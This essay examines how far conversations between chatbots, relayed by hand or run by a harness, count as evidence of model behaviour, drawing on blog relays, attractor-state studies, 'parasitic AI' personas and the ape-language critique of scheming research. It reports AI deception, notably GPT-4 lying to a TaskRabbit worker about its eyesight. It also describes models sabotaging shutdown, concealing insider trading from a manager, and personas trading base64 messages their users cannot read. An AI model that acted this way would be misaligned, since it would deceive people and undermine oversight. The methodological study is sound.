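# Human-relayed conversations between language models as evidence of how models behave

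## How two chatbots are made to talk, by hand and by program

In a human-relayed conversation between language models, or relay for short, a person copies every message from one chatbot to the other by hand. This person, the relayer, usually keeps two browser windows open. Many relayers publish the transcripts as evidence of how models treat each other, such as whether they argue, flatter each other or drift into philosophy. Researchers also study conversations between models, but they mostly use a program to pass the messages. How much a transcript can show depends on how it was produced.

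Richard Coyne's blog post *Pond algae* describes a small test of whether two chatbots, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, could solve a problem together. Coyne told both to play someone experienced in gardening and keep replies under 50 words, then opened with "My pond is full of algae." ChatGPT attributed the algae to excess nutrients and suggested regular cleaning, fewer fish, more plants and perhaps a UV filter. Coyne pasted this into Claude, which answered "You're right on track" and gave much the same advice. The conversation ran to nine replies, and the last three contain only thanks and good wishes.

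Coyne then asked ChatGPT for a summary. The summary began "You sought advice for controlling algae in your pond" and listed water hyacinths among ChatGPT's own recommendations, although Claude had suggested them. When Coyne asked whether "I" (meaning Claude) had added anything, ChatGPT credited "you" with the hyacinths. ChatGPT never mentioned a second chatbot, because of what a chatbot reads before it replies.

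### What a model reads, and how it replies

A model writes each reply from its context, which is all the text it receives at that moment, including text the user cannot see. By default, nothing else carries over from one reply to the next. Researchers mostly reach models through an API, which lets their own programs send text to the model directly. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for developers, describes the company's API as "stateless", meaning that the developer's program has to send the whole conversation with every request. In a chat app, which is how most people use these models, the app does this without showing the user, and it may also add hidden text or drop old messages. Anthropic tells developers that they can write Claude's earlier messages themselves, so the history may include replies Claude never gave.

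The model builds its reply out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score *z* for every possible next token, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how strongly the draw favours the leading candidates:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes the probabilities to 69% and 31%. Because the less likely token can still be drawn, the same context can produce different replies. In a conversation these differences accumulate, since every token drawn becomes part of the context for all that follow. If Coyne had run the pond conversation again from the same first line, the hyacinths might never have come up.

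A chat model's context is a list of labelled messages. The system prompt holds instructions that a developer or operator places before the conversation, user turns hold what others tell the model, and assistant turns hold what the model has said. OpenAI sets out these roles in its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026 but did not mention any change to the roles when it announced the revision in its *Model Release Notes*. The company trains its models on conversations in this format and designs them to play only the assistant. Anthropic also trains its models on alternating user and assistant turns.

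None of these roles is meant for another chatbot. OpenAI defines the user role as covering input from end users, but also as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". In a relay, the other model's words go in this role, as if the relayer had typed them. Coyne's next attempt, *Manufacturing debate* (2024), shows this. Coyne asked ChatGPT to argue that AIs talking to each other are good for society and had Claude argue the opposite. Claude's messages grew heated and included stage directions about fists on tables. ChatGPT's summary attributed Claude's arguments to Coyne: "You advocate for a total ban on AI". Coyne revealed only afterwards that Claude had written those messages.

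The ChatGPT and Claude windows therefore contain the same conversation, but in each one the model's own words are in the assistant turns and the other model's words are in the user turns.

### One exchange by hand

Carrying messages sounds like clerical work. It involves a decision at nearly every step.

1. The relayer picks two chatbots, opens a chat with each and decides what to tell them beforehand. Coyne gave both the same role for the pond and opposite roles for the debate.
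2. The relayer writes the opening message and chooses which model gets it.
3. The first model replies. The relayer can accept the reply or ask the app to regenerate it, which draws a fresh reply from the same context. A published transcript looks the same either way.
4. The relayer copies the reply, whole or in part.
5. The relayer pastes it into the other window and decides whether to add anything, such as a label ("this is from ChatGPT"), a question or a nudge. Coyne was itching to ask about bog filters and the science of algal blooms, and held back. Coyne does not report whether Claude also got the line about the pond. If it didn't, the first thing in its chat after the gardening instruction was a paragraph of advice, which would explain why it answered like a colleague approving someone's work.
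6. The second model replies, and the same choices come round again in the other direction.
7. The relayer decides when to stop. A chat app waits for the next message, so the conversation lasts as long as someone keeps pasting. Coyne stopped the pond conversation once it had shrunk to pleasantries.
8. The relayer decides what to publish: the whole exchange, the best part of it, or nothing.

In the pond conversation alone, Coyne had nine chances to regenerate a reply and eight to edit one before passing it to the other chatbot. There is no sign that Coyne did either, but readers have to trust that this is so. Coyne remarks that some of the many such transcripts online are "real, fake or doctored".

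Some tools automate only part of the relaying. Tom's Guide's *I found an easier way to transfer my chats* describes a browser extension, ThreadPort, that pastes a ChatGPT conversation into Claude and adds its own instruction to absorb the transcript as context and carry on naturally. This saves some copying, but the user no longer makes the choice in step 5. Claude receives a whole conversation to continue, whereas a person relaying by hand would have pasted in a single message for it to answer.

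### The same conversation by program

A harness is a program that automatically passes messages between models and records them. Sandler, Choung and colleagues built an early one, the Coordinator Program, for *A Linguistic Comparison between Human and ChatGPT-Generated Conversations* (2024). It connected two copies of ChatGPT-3.5 and produced about 19,500 short dialogues in roughly 48 hours, for comparison with the same number of dialogues between people.

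The core of such a program is short. The version below follows the loop Henry Zhang published in *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, but adds a turn limit and notes in brackets on who or what decides each step.

```
write system prompts for A and B            [experimenter, beforehand]
message = the opening message               [experimenter, beforehand]

repeat up to the turn limit:                [experimenter, beforehand]
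    add message to A's history as a user turn
    reply = A's answer to A's history       [model A, by sampling]
    add reply to A's history as an assistant turn

    add reply to B's history as a user turn
    message = B's answer to B's history     [model B, by sampling]
    add message to B's history as an assistant turn

save both histories                         [program, every time]
```

When a program runs the conversation, each model receives the other's words in its user turns, as in a relay, but nobody makes any choices during the run. The program copies the whole of the first reply it gets and adds nothing. Before the run, the experimenter chooses the models, the system prompts, the temperature, the length and the opening message, which researchers call the seed prompt. Afterwards, the experimenter still chooses which runs to report and which lines to quote.

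Those early choices vary a lot. aryaj, Nanda and Rajamanoharan (2026), in *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, mostly used self-play, in which two copies of one model talk to each other. They were looking for attractor states, the styles or topics that a model's long conversations keep ending in regardless of how they began. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, compared self-play with mixed-play, in which two different models talk, and had their models debate 20 controversial topics.

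| Harness | Seed prompt | Other instructions | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandler and colleagues | a situation tied to an emotion | do not write the other speaker's lines | after three or four turns |
| Zhang | "Hello there" | "You are a helpful assistant" | when Zhang interrupts it |
| aryaj, Nanda and Rajamanoharan | one of five open invitations, such as "Feel free to pursue whatever you want." | "You are a helpful assistant" | after 30 turns |
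| Ko and Geiping | a neutral statement on the topic | support or oppose the statement, with reasons supplied | after 20 turns (10 for Claude Opus 4.5, to save money) |

*The settings are those of each harness's basic runs.*

A harness can also let people take part. Zhang's lets its operator take over either model's turn, and Zhang used this to impersonate one of two Claudes in mid-conversation. A program also does not always do what its author intended. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) paired chat models with a simulated user, but its harness sent one model its system prompt under a label that the model's chat format discarded, so that model ran on its built-in default instructions instead. The researchers were able to find and report the error because they could inspect the code.

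### Four kinds of claim

People draw very different conclusions from these conversations, and some conclusions need far more evidence than others.

The most modest kind of claim is an existence claim, that a model can produce a behavior at least once under stated conditions. One example is the claim that ChatGPT and Claude, both playing gardeners, can end up exchanging only thanks. Coyne's one transcript is enough to establish this if it is genuine and complete.

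A frequency claim states how often the behavior occurs under stated conditions. Supporting one takes many runs, since a single transcript is almost no evidence of frequency. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) draws a related distinction between capability, a model's ability to do something, and propensity, its tendency to try. Anthropic ran 200 self-play conversations per model, according to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Consciousness was the most common topic for two of the older models, at about 72% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 35% for Claude Opus 4. Ko and Geiping cite a 2025 Anthropic figure of "upward of 90%" for Opus 4. The two Opus 4 figures count different things, and either would mislead if quoted without its conditions. The 35% is the share for a single topic, while the 90%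 covers conversations that moved from philosophy through mutual gratitude into near-wordless symbols.

A causal claim is about what produced a behavior, such as the other model's words. Ko and Geiping found that Claude Haiku 4.5 pulls its partners toward its own habits, including commentary on the conversation itself, and that GPT-4.1 nano is especially easy to influence. A single debate between those two could not have shown this, since GPT-4.1 nano might have drifted the same way with any partner. So Ko and Geiping also had each model debate a copy of itself under the same rules, and measured how much its replies changed when its partner was a different model.

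The most ambitious claim is the transfer claim, that behavior seen in one setting will also occur in another, such as everyday use. aryaj, Nanda and Rajamanoharan wondered whether the drift they saw in their harness also happens on Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post. Conversations about consciousness were among the most upvoted there. That is suggestive, but upvotes measure popularity, and most conversations could still end up on other subjects.

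Opinions on the value of relays fall into roughly three groups. Coyne treats them as evidence, and concluded from the debate that it is hard to build AI that really responds to arguments without a human in the loop. The sceptics' case comes from Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, who compare research on whether AI systems scheme to the ape-language studies of the 1970s, which relied on anecdote and unconsciously cued the animals. They do not discuss relays, but the same criticism easily applies. Ko and Geiping and others who build harnesses think conversations between models are well worth studying, and want them run many times under fixed conditions. Some people share more than one of these views. Bowman and Fish, two Anthropic researchers interviewed in *Claude Finds God*, had seen transcripts of blissed-out Claudes online without knowing quite what they were. Fish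 assumed they involved a fair amount of steering, until the same behaviour appeared in experiments that Fish had designed to lead the models as little as possible.

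## The case for treating hand-carried conversations as evidence

Fish's change of mind is the best argument that people who publish relays have. If a specialist at the company that makes the model can mistake a real finding for the result of steering, other researchers may also be too quick to dismiss what amateurs post.

In an August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Fish described connecting two copies of Claude and telling them they could do whatever they wanted. Fish had also built software to sort the finished conversations by topic and mood, and spent "one surreal night" reading them, according to the interview with Bowman and Fish. The details varied, but every conversation drifted into what Anthropic named the "spiritual bliss attractor state". By the end, a copy of Claude might send many empty messages and then a single candle emoji.

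Bowman calls this the default outcome, especially for Opus. Firm instructions could steer the models elsewhere, but if they were only given a topic, they would finish discussing it, thank each other and drift into bliss anyway.

Fish says that earlier Anthropic models do the same to varying degrees, and that the company happened to start running such experiments while studying its newest models closely. So the behavior existed before Anthropic ran these experiments, and people had already posted some examples online. Fish nevertheless discovered it through experiments on something else, not through those transcripts. Readers could not tell whether a posted conversation was spontaneous or steered, so even an accurate transcript was not much use.

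### The style that Bowman could not reproduce

Bowman once used online transcripts to guide an experiment, and it mostly failed. The transcripts came from the "infinite backrooms", where Claudes exchanged prophecies about the end of the world in the style of an old computer terminal. Bowman was looking for surprising behavior and thought this was a good place to find it. Bowman's prompts adapted the online ones rather than copying them exactly, and they produced almost none of the backrooms style, but the bliss pattern kept appearing.

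The backrooms conversations ran automatically, without a person relaying the messages. The Daily Dot reported in October 2024 that the designer Andy Ayrey set up several bots on Claude 3 Opus and left them to talk to each other. Know Your Meme's *Claude Backrooms* dates the website to March 2024 and describes it as "purporting to host" dialogues between two Claudes. robbie-wasabi's *Multi-Model Infinite Backrooms* adapts Ayrey's experiment into a script that lets OpenAI's models talk to Anthropic's. jsonallen's *UniversalBackrooms* is a replication that calls the models through the API and logs every conversation. Someone who sees an excerpt on social media can't tell whether a person or a script passed the messages along, because the conversation looks the same either way.

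jsonallen's notes also suggest why Bowman got so little. In the terminal role-play, Claude 3 Opus behaved as expected. GPT-4o did not "go very deep", and OpenAI's o1-preview failed to grasp that it was in a conversation and wrote both parts. jsonallen had also deleted a line saying that a user would guide the conversation, because this wasn't always true, and suspected that the deletion was making Claude 3.5 Sonnet refuse to play. If the style depends that much on the model and the wording, Bowman's failure is no reason to think the originals were fake.

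It is hard to tell from a transcript how general the behavior in it is. Bliss and backrooms prophecy both looked like strange things that Claudes do when left alone together, but bliss turned out to appear under almost any open-ended prompt, while backrooms prophecy seems to need a particular model and script.

### The app that everyone else uses

Relayers also argue that their conversations are more realistic. A typical harness reaches its models through the API and starts them with an empty history and a line or two of instructions. Hardly anyone uses a chatbot that way. A relay goes through the ordinary app, so it includes whatever the app adds and sometimes months of a person's earlier chats.

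Bowman has a related worry about laboratory tests. In one, Claude was managing an inbox in which every email described terrible wrongdoing. Claude gathered the evidence and sent it to an address that began "investigative.reporter". Bowman thinks Claude did not really expect to reach a reporter at that address, and he reads the episode as role-play. Fish said in the same interview that Anthropic did not yet know clearly how well its tests predicted behavior in real use. Fish's welfare assessment of Claude Opus 4 also included a separate analysis of conversations with real users.

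A glitch that users found in the summer of 2026 shows what the app can contribute, although it involved one chatbot and no relaying. When people sent Claude Opus 5 only the words "see the below —", it sometimes carried on writing as though it were completing someone's document. Word spread over Twitter, Reddit and the forum LessWrong within days. Luke Nicholls, who studies how chatbots reinforce delusions, describes the glitch in *What Claude Saw Below* (2026). Nicholls generated several hundred of these replies, including a medical journal's rejection letter for a study that Nicholls had never run and a biography of Nicholls's late father.

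The glitch also worked through the API, so a program could have found it. But the letter drew on memories the app had saved about Nicholls, which a program starting from an empty history would not have had. A formal study might also have started too late, because companies change their apps without warning. The first posts Nicholls could trace date from July 27, and from August 2 Nicholls could no longer trigger the glitch reliably in Opus 5, perhaps because Anthropic had fixed it.

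The drawback of memory is that it ties replies to one person's habits. Delusion was by far the most common theme in Nicholls's replies, most likely because that was Nicholls's usual topic with Claude. A relay between two well-used accounts is still closer to ordinary use than a fresh API call, but people rarely use chatbots to exchange essays through a human go-between, so the realism is limited to the software.

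Anyone with two free accounts can also run a relay, without code or a research budget. Nobody can list in advance all the odd things a model might do, so it helps to have many people trying things for their own reasons. They will create situations that no experimenter would think to plan.

### Lopez's fieldwork on Reddit

That is roughly how the most elaborate collection of hand-carried messages came about. Adele Lopez wanted to know what chatbots were doing with users who had become delusional. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Lopez went through hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts on Reddit and a few other sites, without AI assistance in case an AI sabotaged the work.

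In a typical account, a user reported in April 2025 that ChatGPT had "awakened" as a persona. The user soon began posting the persona's manifestos, which were full of spirals and alchemical symbols. The pair, which users called a "dyad", then started a project, such as a new forum or a collection of "seeds", short prompts meant to wake similar personas in other people's chats. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and they worked about half the time.

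On some of these forums, two users would paste messages back and forth so that their personas could hold long conversations with each other. The personas mostly declared and affirmed each other's self-awareness. Their messages opened with a sort of call sign and closed with an elaborate sign-off, which Lopez believes exist partly to show the user which part to copy. If so, some of what looks like ritual between two AIs is instructions for the person relaying the messages. A harness copies every reply whole, so it would give the models no reason to write such instructions.

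One pair of personas switched to base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits that people can't read at sight. Lopez decoded the messages and found, among other things, commitments to non-violence and the preservation of life. Some of the code was corrupted and the spelling had got much worse, which persuaded Lopez that the models were encoding the text themselves rather than running a program. The two users presumably no longer knew what they were relaying, and it is hard to imagine a researcher planning such an experiment.

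Lopez's dates also support the argument about apps. The pattern barely existed before January 2025 and grew rapidly from the start of April. Many users attributed this growth to a new feature that let ChatGPT remember past chats. OpenAI released that feature on April 10, slightly too late to explain the growth, so Lopez mainly blames a March 27 update for starting it. Lopez still thinks memory mattered, because it let the mood of one chat carry over to the next.

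Lopez then relayed one of the posted messages, which consisted almost entirely of emoji and symbols, by pasting it into several models and telling them only that it was meant for an AI. Partway through, Lopez noticed that the paste had lost a ">" at the beginning and the numbers from a list, and had to redo some of the translations. ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both interpreted it as a message about minds that nobody should chain up. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, interpreted it as advice on protecting human imagination, and Claude Sonnet 4 repeatedly denied that it contained a message. Lopez concluded that the symbols did convey something, but poorly. We know about the pasting error only because Lopez mentioned it. Someone relaying for fun might never have noticed it, and the published result would have looked just as tidy.

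Some readers ran their own checks and reported them in the comments. One gave the AI search engine Perplexity some gibberish typed years before, and it could not find a meaning, which suggests that a chatbot will not find a message in just anything. Another gave two models text from a joke generator of new-age nonsense. Both replied in full mystical style, even though no other AI was involved. Scrambled excerpts from two esoteric books did not have this effect, so the reader guessed that the input has to be at least slightly coherent. These tests are tiny, but they are free to run, and the second weakens the case for reading a mystical reply as one AI recognising another.

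### The people doing the pasting

nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on language models, objected that Lopez had hardly looked at the humans. What did they believe about these texts, and why did they post them or paste them into ChatGPT? Perhaps they thought they were helping fellow sentient beings in trouble. That might be a mistake, but it would be misguided altruism, which is a poor fit for the word "parasite". nostalgebraist compared the post to a study of Christianity that treats the Bible as a strange text that makes people copy it, and never mentions that Christians believe what it says. To predict which texts will spread, you have to know what makes people choose to spread them.

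Lopez replied that most of the users take the ideas at least somewhat seriously, and feel hopeful and special for being part of a new era. Lopez accepted that many act out of altruism or curiosity, but thought that the personas had also created and reinforced an inflated sense of self-importance. Other commenters doubted that the personas had created it, since people prone to such episodes often already think of themselves as overlooked geniuses. Lopez also defended the word "parasite", arguing that it still applies when the host is happy to carry the parasite. Lopez had said little about individual users' beliefs, partly to avoid psychoanalysing strangers or exposing them to hostility.

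That is a decent reason, but it leaves nostalgebraist's main question open. Lopez had recorded 115 cases, some harmless, and had covered only about half of one directory of the relevant forums. Full transcripts were "few and far between". Such a collection can show that the pattern exists, but finding out why people kept pasting would take interviews, which Lopez agreed would help.

How serious the gap is depends on what the evidence is about. It may be about people and models together, as it mostly is in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*. In that case, the person who carries the messages is part of the phenomenon, and if you replaced the users with a program that connected the chatbots, you would lose what you set out to study.

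*Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up to Lopez's post, argues that what reproduces is a pattern of information held in both models and people, and that the persona is only a symptom. It predicts that the pattern will evolve differently depending on how it spreads. If a persona depends on a long private relationship, selection should work against ruining its user. A persona that spreads through public posts needs the user only until the posts are up, so it can do more harm. Where models pass the pattern directly to each other, nothing selects against harming people. The essay also describes how it could be proved wrong. If the phenomenon still looks uniform in late 2026, with the same style and the same kind of user, selection is probably weak. Testing that prediction requires records of what the human carriers do.

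One of Lopez's commenters fed chat transcripts from one model to another, then had the AI condense itself into a short "personality sigil", which took up less room than a transcript and brought the persona back in new chats. Around then, the commenter entered a state of boundless energy and grandiose ideas that lasted for months. The conversations are nearly worthless as evidence about any one of the models, but they are interesting evidence of what can happen between a person and several chatbots, and Lopez asked to see the unedited chats.

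Relayers more often want to make a claim about the models alone. The person in the middle is then a confound, another possible cause of the result that the design can't separate from the one of interest. That person's influence could be strong. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Fish said that Claude starts out uncertain when asked about its own welfare, but its answers shift with the biases of whoever is asking. An interviewer can easily lead it to flat denial, or to being "ready to take up arms" for AI welfare. A relayer who hopes to see two models become conscious could influence both in the same way.

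Lopez ran into this problem when asked whether the personas were really pursuing goals. Almost anything they did could also be the work of a human with only a little motivation. Lopez thought the best evidence that the personas had goals was that users with very different interests ended up with the same themes, and that some were upset to find their private insights in other people's posts. But users were also passing seeds around, so Lopez found it hard to tell whether the themes had arisen separately or spread from one person to the next.

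## The case against, drawn from animal research

Lopez could not tell how much of a persona's behavior came from the user. People who study animals have had this problem for more than a century. In the early 1900s, crowds marvelled at Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by stamping a hoof the right number of times. Hans couldn't do arithmetic. His trainer was unknowingly giving a small bodily signal when Hans had to respond. Because the trainer was sincere, asking whether anyone was cheating would not have exposed the signal.

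In July 2025, Summerfield and colleagues warned that researchers who study whether AI systems scheme (covertly pursue goals that conflict with what people want) risk a similar mistake. They mainly compare this research to the attempt to teach apes language, in which a whole field of trained scientists misled itself for years. Their warning was about formal research, which at least tends to publish its code and transcripts, so it applies even more strongly to relayed conversations.

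### What Terrace recorded, and what the counts showed

Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe almost as their child and taught her 132 signs of American Sign Language. When Washoe saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which seemed to be a word she had invented. Francine Patterson, who taught a gorilla called Koko, said that language was "no longer the exclusive domain of man". The Columbia psychologist Herbert Terrace also began as an enthusiast, and hoped to take a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky to Africa as an interpreter.

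Terrace kept better records than the others. Terrace, Petitto and colleagues (1979) explain in *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* that Nim's teachers whispered each sign into a cassette recorder and noted whether it was spontaneous or prompted. They counted a sign as learned only if three observers had independently seen Nim use it spontaneously and he had used it spontaneously on five consecutive days. By September 1977, Nim had learned 125 signs.

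Over about a year and a half, the teachers logged 19,203 combinations of two or more signs, and these looked a lot like grammar. In two-sign combinations, Nim put "more" first 974 times and second only 124 times. Perhaps Nim just liked to begin with some signs and end with others. To test this, the researchers predicted how often each type of pair would occur if position habits were all that mattered:

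p(A then B) = p(A comes first) × p(B comes second)

Across 124 pairs, the correlation between these predictions and what Nim did was 0.0036, or practically zero, so habit could not explain the pattern. If the team had stopped there, it would have had good statistical evidence that an ape was following rules of word order.

Over 19 months Nim's vocabulary roughly tripled, but his average utterance never got longer than 1.6 signs. He made longer utterances mostly by repeating signs, and his most common four-sign combination was "eat drink eat drink".

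The researchers then checked each of Nim's utterances on three and a half hours of videotape against what the teacher had just signed. They compared the results with a study of children talking to adults.

| Share of utterances | Nim | Children at a similar stage |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the adult's without a clear pause | 87% | 69.2% |
| Only repeated all or part of the adult's | 39.1% | 18% |
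| Repeated part of the adult's and added something | 7.3% | 21.2% |

*The 39.1% covers only utterances that directly followed the teacher's. As a share of everything Nim signed on the tapes, it comes to about 34%.*

Nim signed at the same time as the teacher in about seven utterances out of ten. Neither the teachers nor the many visiting experts fluent in sign language had realised how much Nim depended on the teachers.

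Terrace and colleagues found the same thing in films of other apes. In one film, every one of Washoe's 35 multi-sign sequences followed a similar utterance or a prompt from the teacher. Two of the films, one made by the Gardners and one for television, presented "baby in my drink" as a creative use of language, but the footage showed a teacher pointing first to a doll and then to the cup it was in. Washoe signed "water bird" just after someone asked her "what that?", and she may simply have named the water and then the bird.

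Some researchers dispute what the imitation means. A paper led by Gillespie-Lynch (2011) argues that bonobos, chimpanzees and humans all imitate at certain stages of learning, so imitation does not set apes apart from children. Terrace, by contrast, now argues in *Why Chimpanzees Can't Learn Language* that chimpanzees can't even learn words. Researchers could not have had this debate using the teachers' log alone, because it contained thousands of Nim's combinations but hardly any of what the teachers were signing at the time. A relay excerpt that omits the relayer's own messages has the same gap.

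### Four criticisms, and how well they fit relays

Summerfield and colleagues make four criticisms of research on scheming. The first, that it relies on anecdotes, applies directly to relays. In their example, a tennis player calls a serve out when it was in. The player may be cheating or may have made an honest mistake, and only a record of many calls can show which. Similarly, a model draws its words partly at random, so one strange reply in a relay can't show how the model tends to behave.

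Their second criticism is that many studies have no hypothesis and no proper control condition. In one well-known study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did. The researchers presented this as a warning that models might hide their abilities, but models that were simply following instructions would do the same. Coyne's debate has the same weakness. Coyne told the two chatbots to take opposite sides, so Claude's fists on tables may only show how Claude plays a debater.

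Adding a missing control can change what a result means. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with research on shutdown. One team reported that some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, even when told to allow it, which looked like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda traced much of the behavior to ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task. Most relays report a behavior without testing other explanations in this way. The reader who fed two models text from a joke generator did run such a test, to see whether they needed another AI's message to turn mystical.

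The third criticism is that the research lacks a clear theory of what it is looking for. Ape researchers assumed that they would know language when they saw it, and Summerfield and colleagues think that scheming research has no clearer standard. They suggest retelling an alarming experiment with a harmless story. For example, if someone tells a model to recommend one dessert and also mentions that another is better, nobody worries when the model wavers between them. Yet some reports of models resisting shutdown rest on much the same wavering between two instructions. A relayer who is just exploring doesn't need a theory, but one who concludes that two models recognised each other should be able to say what the conversation would have looked like if they hadn't.

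Finally, the critics object to language that attributes beliefs and intentions to models. An actor can play a gangster convincingly without being willing to hurt anyone offstage. In relayed conversations, this criticism applies mostly to the captions, and it is the weakest of the four. Researchers who defend such language reply that if a model plays characters, the assistant is the character people deal with, and its goals are worth describing as goals. That seems reasonable, provided nobody assumes the character will behave the same way in a different setting.

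### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

A well-known anecdote about AI deception comes from a setup much like a relay, except that one of the two parties was a human. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the model had persuaded a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. GPT-4 had claimed to have a vision impairment. Vice wrote that GPT-4 had deceived a real human "in order to get what it wanted done", though it noted that some details were unclear.

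Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher, not GPT-4, suggested TaskRabbit, and that the researcher also did the browsing because the model couldn't. They add that the prompts and transcript are not public, so nobody can tell what hints the model got.

They are mostly wrong about the transcript. ARC Evals, which ran the test, had published *The TaskRabbit example* online more than a year earlier. It had linked to the document in a post about its first public report, where it said the episode had attracted more attention than expected. The document omits account details and the exact wording of some prompts, but colours show which words came from the model, the program and the researcher.

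The prompt instructed GPT-4 to hire a human to open an account for it with 2Captcha, a paid CAPTCHA-solving service. The prompt also supplied a TaskRabbit login, a debit card and a fake name, Mary Brown. GPT-4 wrote commands such as "click on Chat", and the researcher carried them out and typed back what the page showed. The researcher was "fairly forgiving" when a command was ambiguous.

The worker opened the account, but logging in required another CAPTCHA. GPT-4 planned to delegate this to another copy of itself. The researcher replaced that reasoning with a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 went back to the worker, who solved one and then, when a second appeared, jokingly asked whether "Mary" was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse, then wrote the line about its eyesight. The colours mark both the reasoning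 and the lie as the model's.

Summerfield and colleagues are right about the suggestion and the browsing, but GPT-4 came up with the lie itself. The published parts of the prompt contain no instruction to lie, although giving a model a fake name hints that honesty is optional. The plan also failed. The CAPTCHA had expired by the time GPT-4 tried to submit the answer, plausibly because doing everything through a person took so long.

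At the time, ARC Evals let its staff help a model that was stuck for a seemingly trivial reason, because it wanted to explore abilities just out of the model's reach. For the later report, staff changed the model's behavior only to get past refusals. Relayers who step in to restart a stalled conversation are doing what the earlier rule allowed, usually without marking their own words in a different colour.

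### A hand at the keyboard

Hans and Nim did their own stamping and signing. In facilitated communication, a helper supports a disabled person's hand at a keyboard, which raises the question of which of them is writing the messages. In the early 1990s, many helpers believed that the method had revealed unexpected literacy in people with autism.

Douglas Wheeler and three colleagues tested this at a centre in Schenectady, New York, and published the results in 1993. They fully expected to find evidence that the messages were genuine, according to *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, a post on a website critical of the method. They chose the programme's 12 most competent typists and 9 helpers who firmly believed in the method. Nine of the typists reportedly wrote full sentences or held long conversations with a helper.

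According to the researchers' summary, reproduced in SUNY Cortland's *Abstracts*, the researchers showed the typists pictures of familiar objects and asked them to type the names. In one condition, the helpers supported the typing but could not see the picture. In another, the typists worked without physical support. In the third, typist and helper each saw a picture, and the pictures sometimes differed.

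Over 180 trials, the judges found no clearly correct answer to the typist's picture. That total presumably leaves out trials in which the typist and the helper saw the same picture, because Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi report in *Authorship in Facilitated Communication* that the pairs named the typist's picture correctly only in those trials. When the pictures differed, the only correct names were for the helper's picture.

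Defenders of the method object that people with autism can struggle to find words under pressure. That difficulty might explain wrong answers or silence, but not how someone typed the name of a picture that only the helper had seen.

A second 1993 study, by Eberlin and colleagues, tested 21 people first without facilitation, then with it, and again after 20 hours of training. The helpers could not see or hear the questions in the facilitated tests. Some helpers had noticed new abilities during training, but none appeared in the tests.

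Saloviita and colleagues say that helpers generally seem unaware that they are writing the messages and are surprised by evidence that they are. Wheeler's team warned that asking questions through the typing was unlikely to expose the problem, since whoever controlled the typing would also control the answers. A person relaying messages between chatbots can't settle the matter by asking the chatbots either, since ChatGPT mistook Claude's side of the debate for Coyne's own.

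### Where the comparison breaks down

Facilitated communication is the most damning of these precedents, but it fits relays worst on the question of who wrote the messages. The helpers turned out to be writing them, whereas nobody suspects relayers of unknowingly writing Claude's replies. Relayers can also copy text exactly, and both chat windows keep a record of it, while a helper's pressure on someone's hand leaves none. Copying sometimes goes wrong, as when Lopez lost a symbol and some list numbers, but anyone with both chats can compare them and find the error.

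The other big difference is that you can rerun a model from the same text. Terrace couldn't return Nim to the moment before a teacher signed "eat" and see what he would have done without that cue. With a model, you can delete the relayer's nudge, send everything else again fifty times and count how often the behavior still appears. This makes cueing far easier to test than it was with apes, provided the relayer has kept the model's whole context, which a chat app may not reveal.

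Summerfield and colleagues concede a further difference, which is that models improve so quickly that a study may come out too late to be useful if it waits for every possible control. They therefore accept that researchers should sometimes publish early. This favours relays, which anyone can post the same day.

The analogy does hold for influence that the relayer doesn't notice. A relayer makes choices throughout, often while hoping for a particular outcome. Nim's teachers didn't know they were prompting him, and expert observers missed it too. So a relayer who says "I didn't steer it" may be honest but wrong. The picture test worked because it kept the helpers from knowing the answer, and a relay could be set up similarly, without telling the relayer which model wrote which message.

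Researchers whose work the paper criticises have largely accepted what it says about anecdotes, except that they argue a single case can prove that a behaviour exists. If a company says that its model never lies to users, one genuine transcript of a lie refutes it without a control group. Summerfield and colleagues cite a team that made only this kind of claim. The team's model had traded on an insider tip and then concealed this from a manager, and the team declined to estimate how likely that was in practice. Summerfield and colleagues reply that without repetition nobody knows whether such a case reflects a tendency or a fluke. That is true, but an existence claim doesn't require a tendency. Gupta and colleagues likewise argue that the evidence a study needs depends on what it claims, and they don't want a single standard for all research on misalignment.

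Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, accept several of the criticisms but still work from anecdotes. They collected over 183,420 transcripts that people had posted on X and identified 698 incidents that seemed to involve scheming or related behavior. They use individual cases to show that a behavior occurs outside the laboratory and to suggest hypotheses for experiments. Their collection can't show how common scheming is among all conversations, because people choose what to post. They trust the share links that chat apps generate more than screenshots because, they say, users cannot doctor the links. A relayer could publish a share link for each chat window, so that readers could check that the messages were copied accurately.

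Even a flawless record proves only that the recorded events took place. Nobody doubted that Washoe signed "water" and then "bird" near a swan, but this didn't show that Washoe had invented a word. Similarly, a transcript of two chatbots writing "I recognise you" to each other proves that they wrote it, but doesn't establish whether any recognition took place.

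## The case for running the conversations by program

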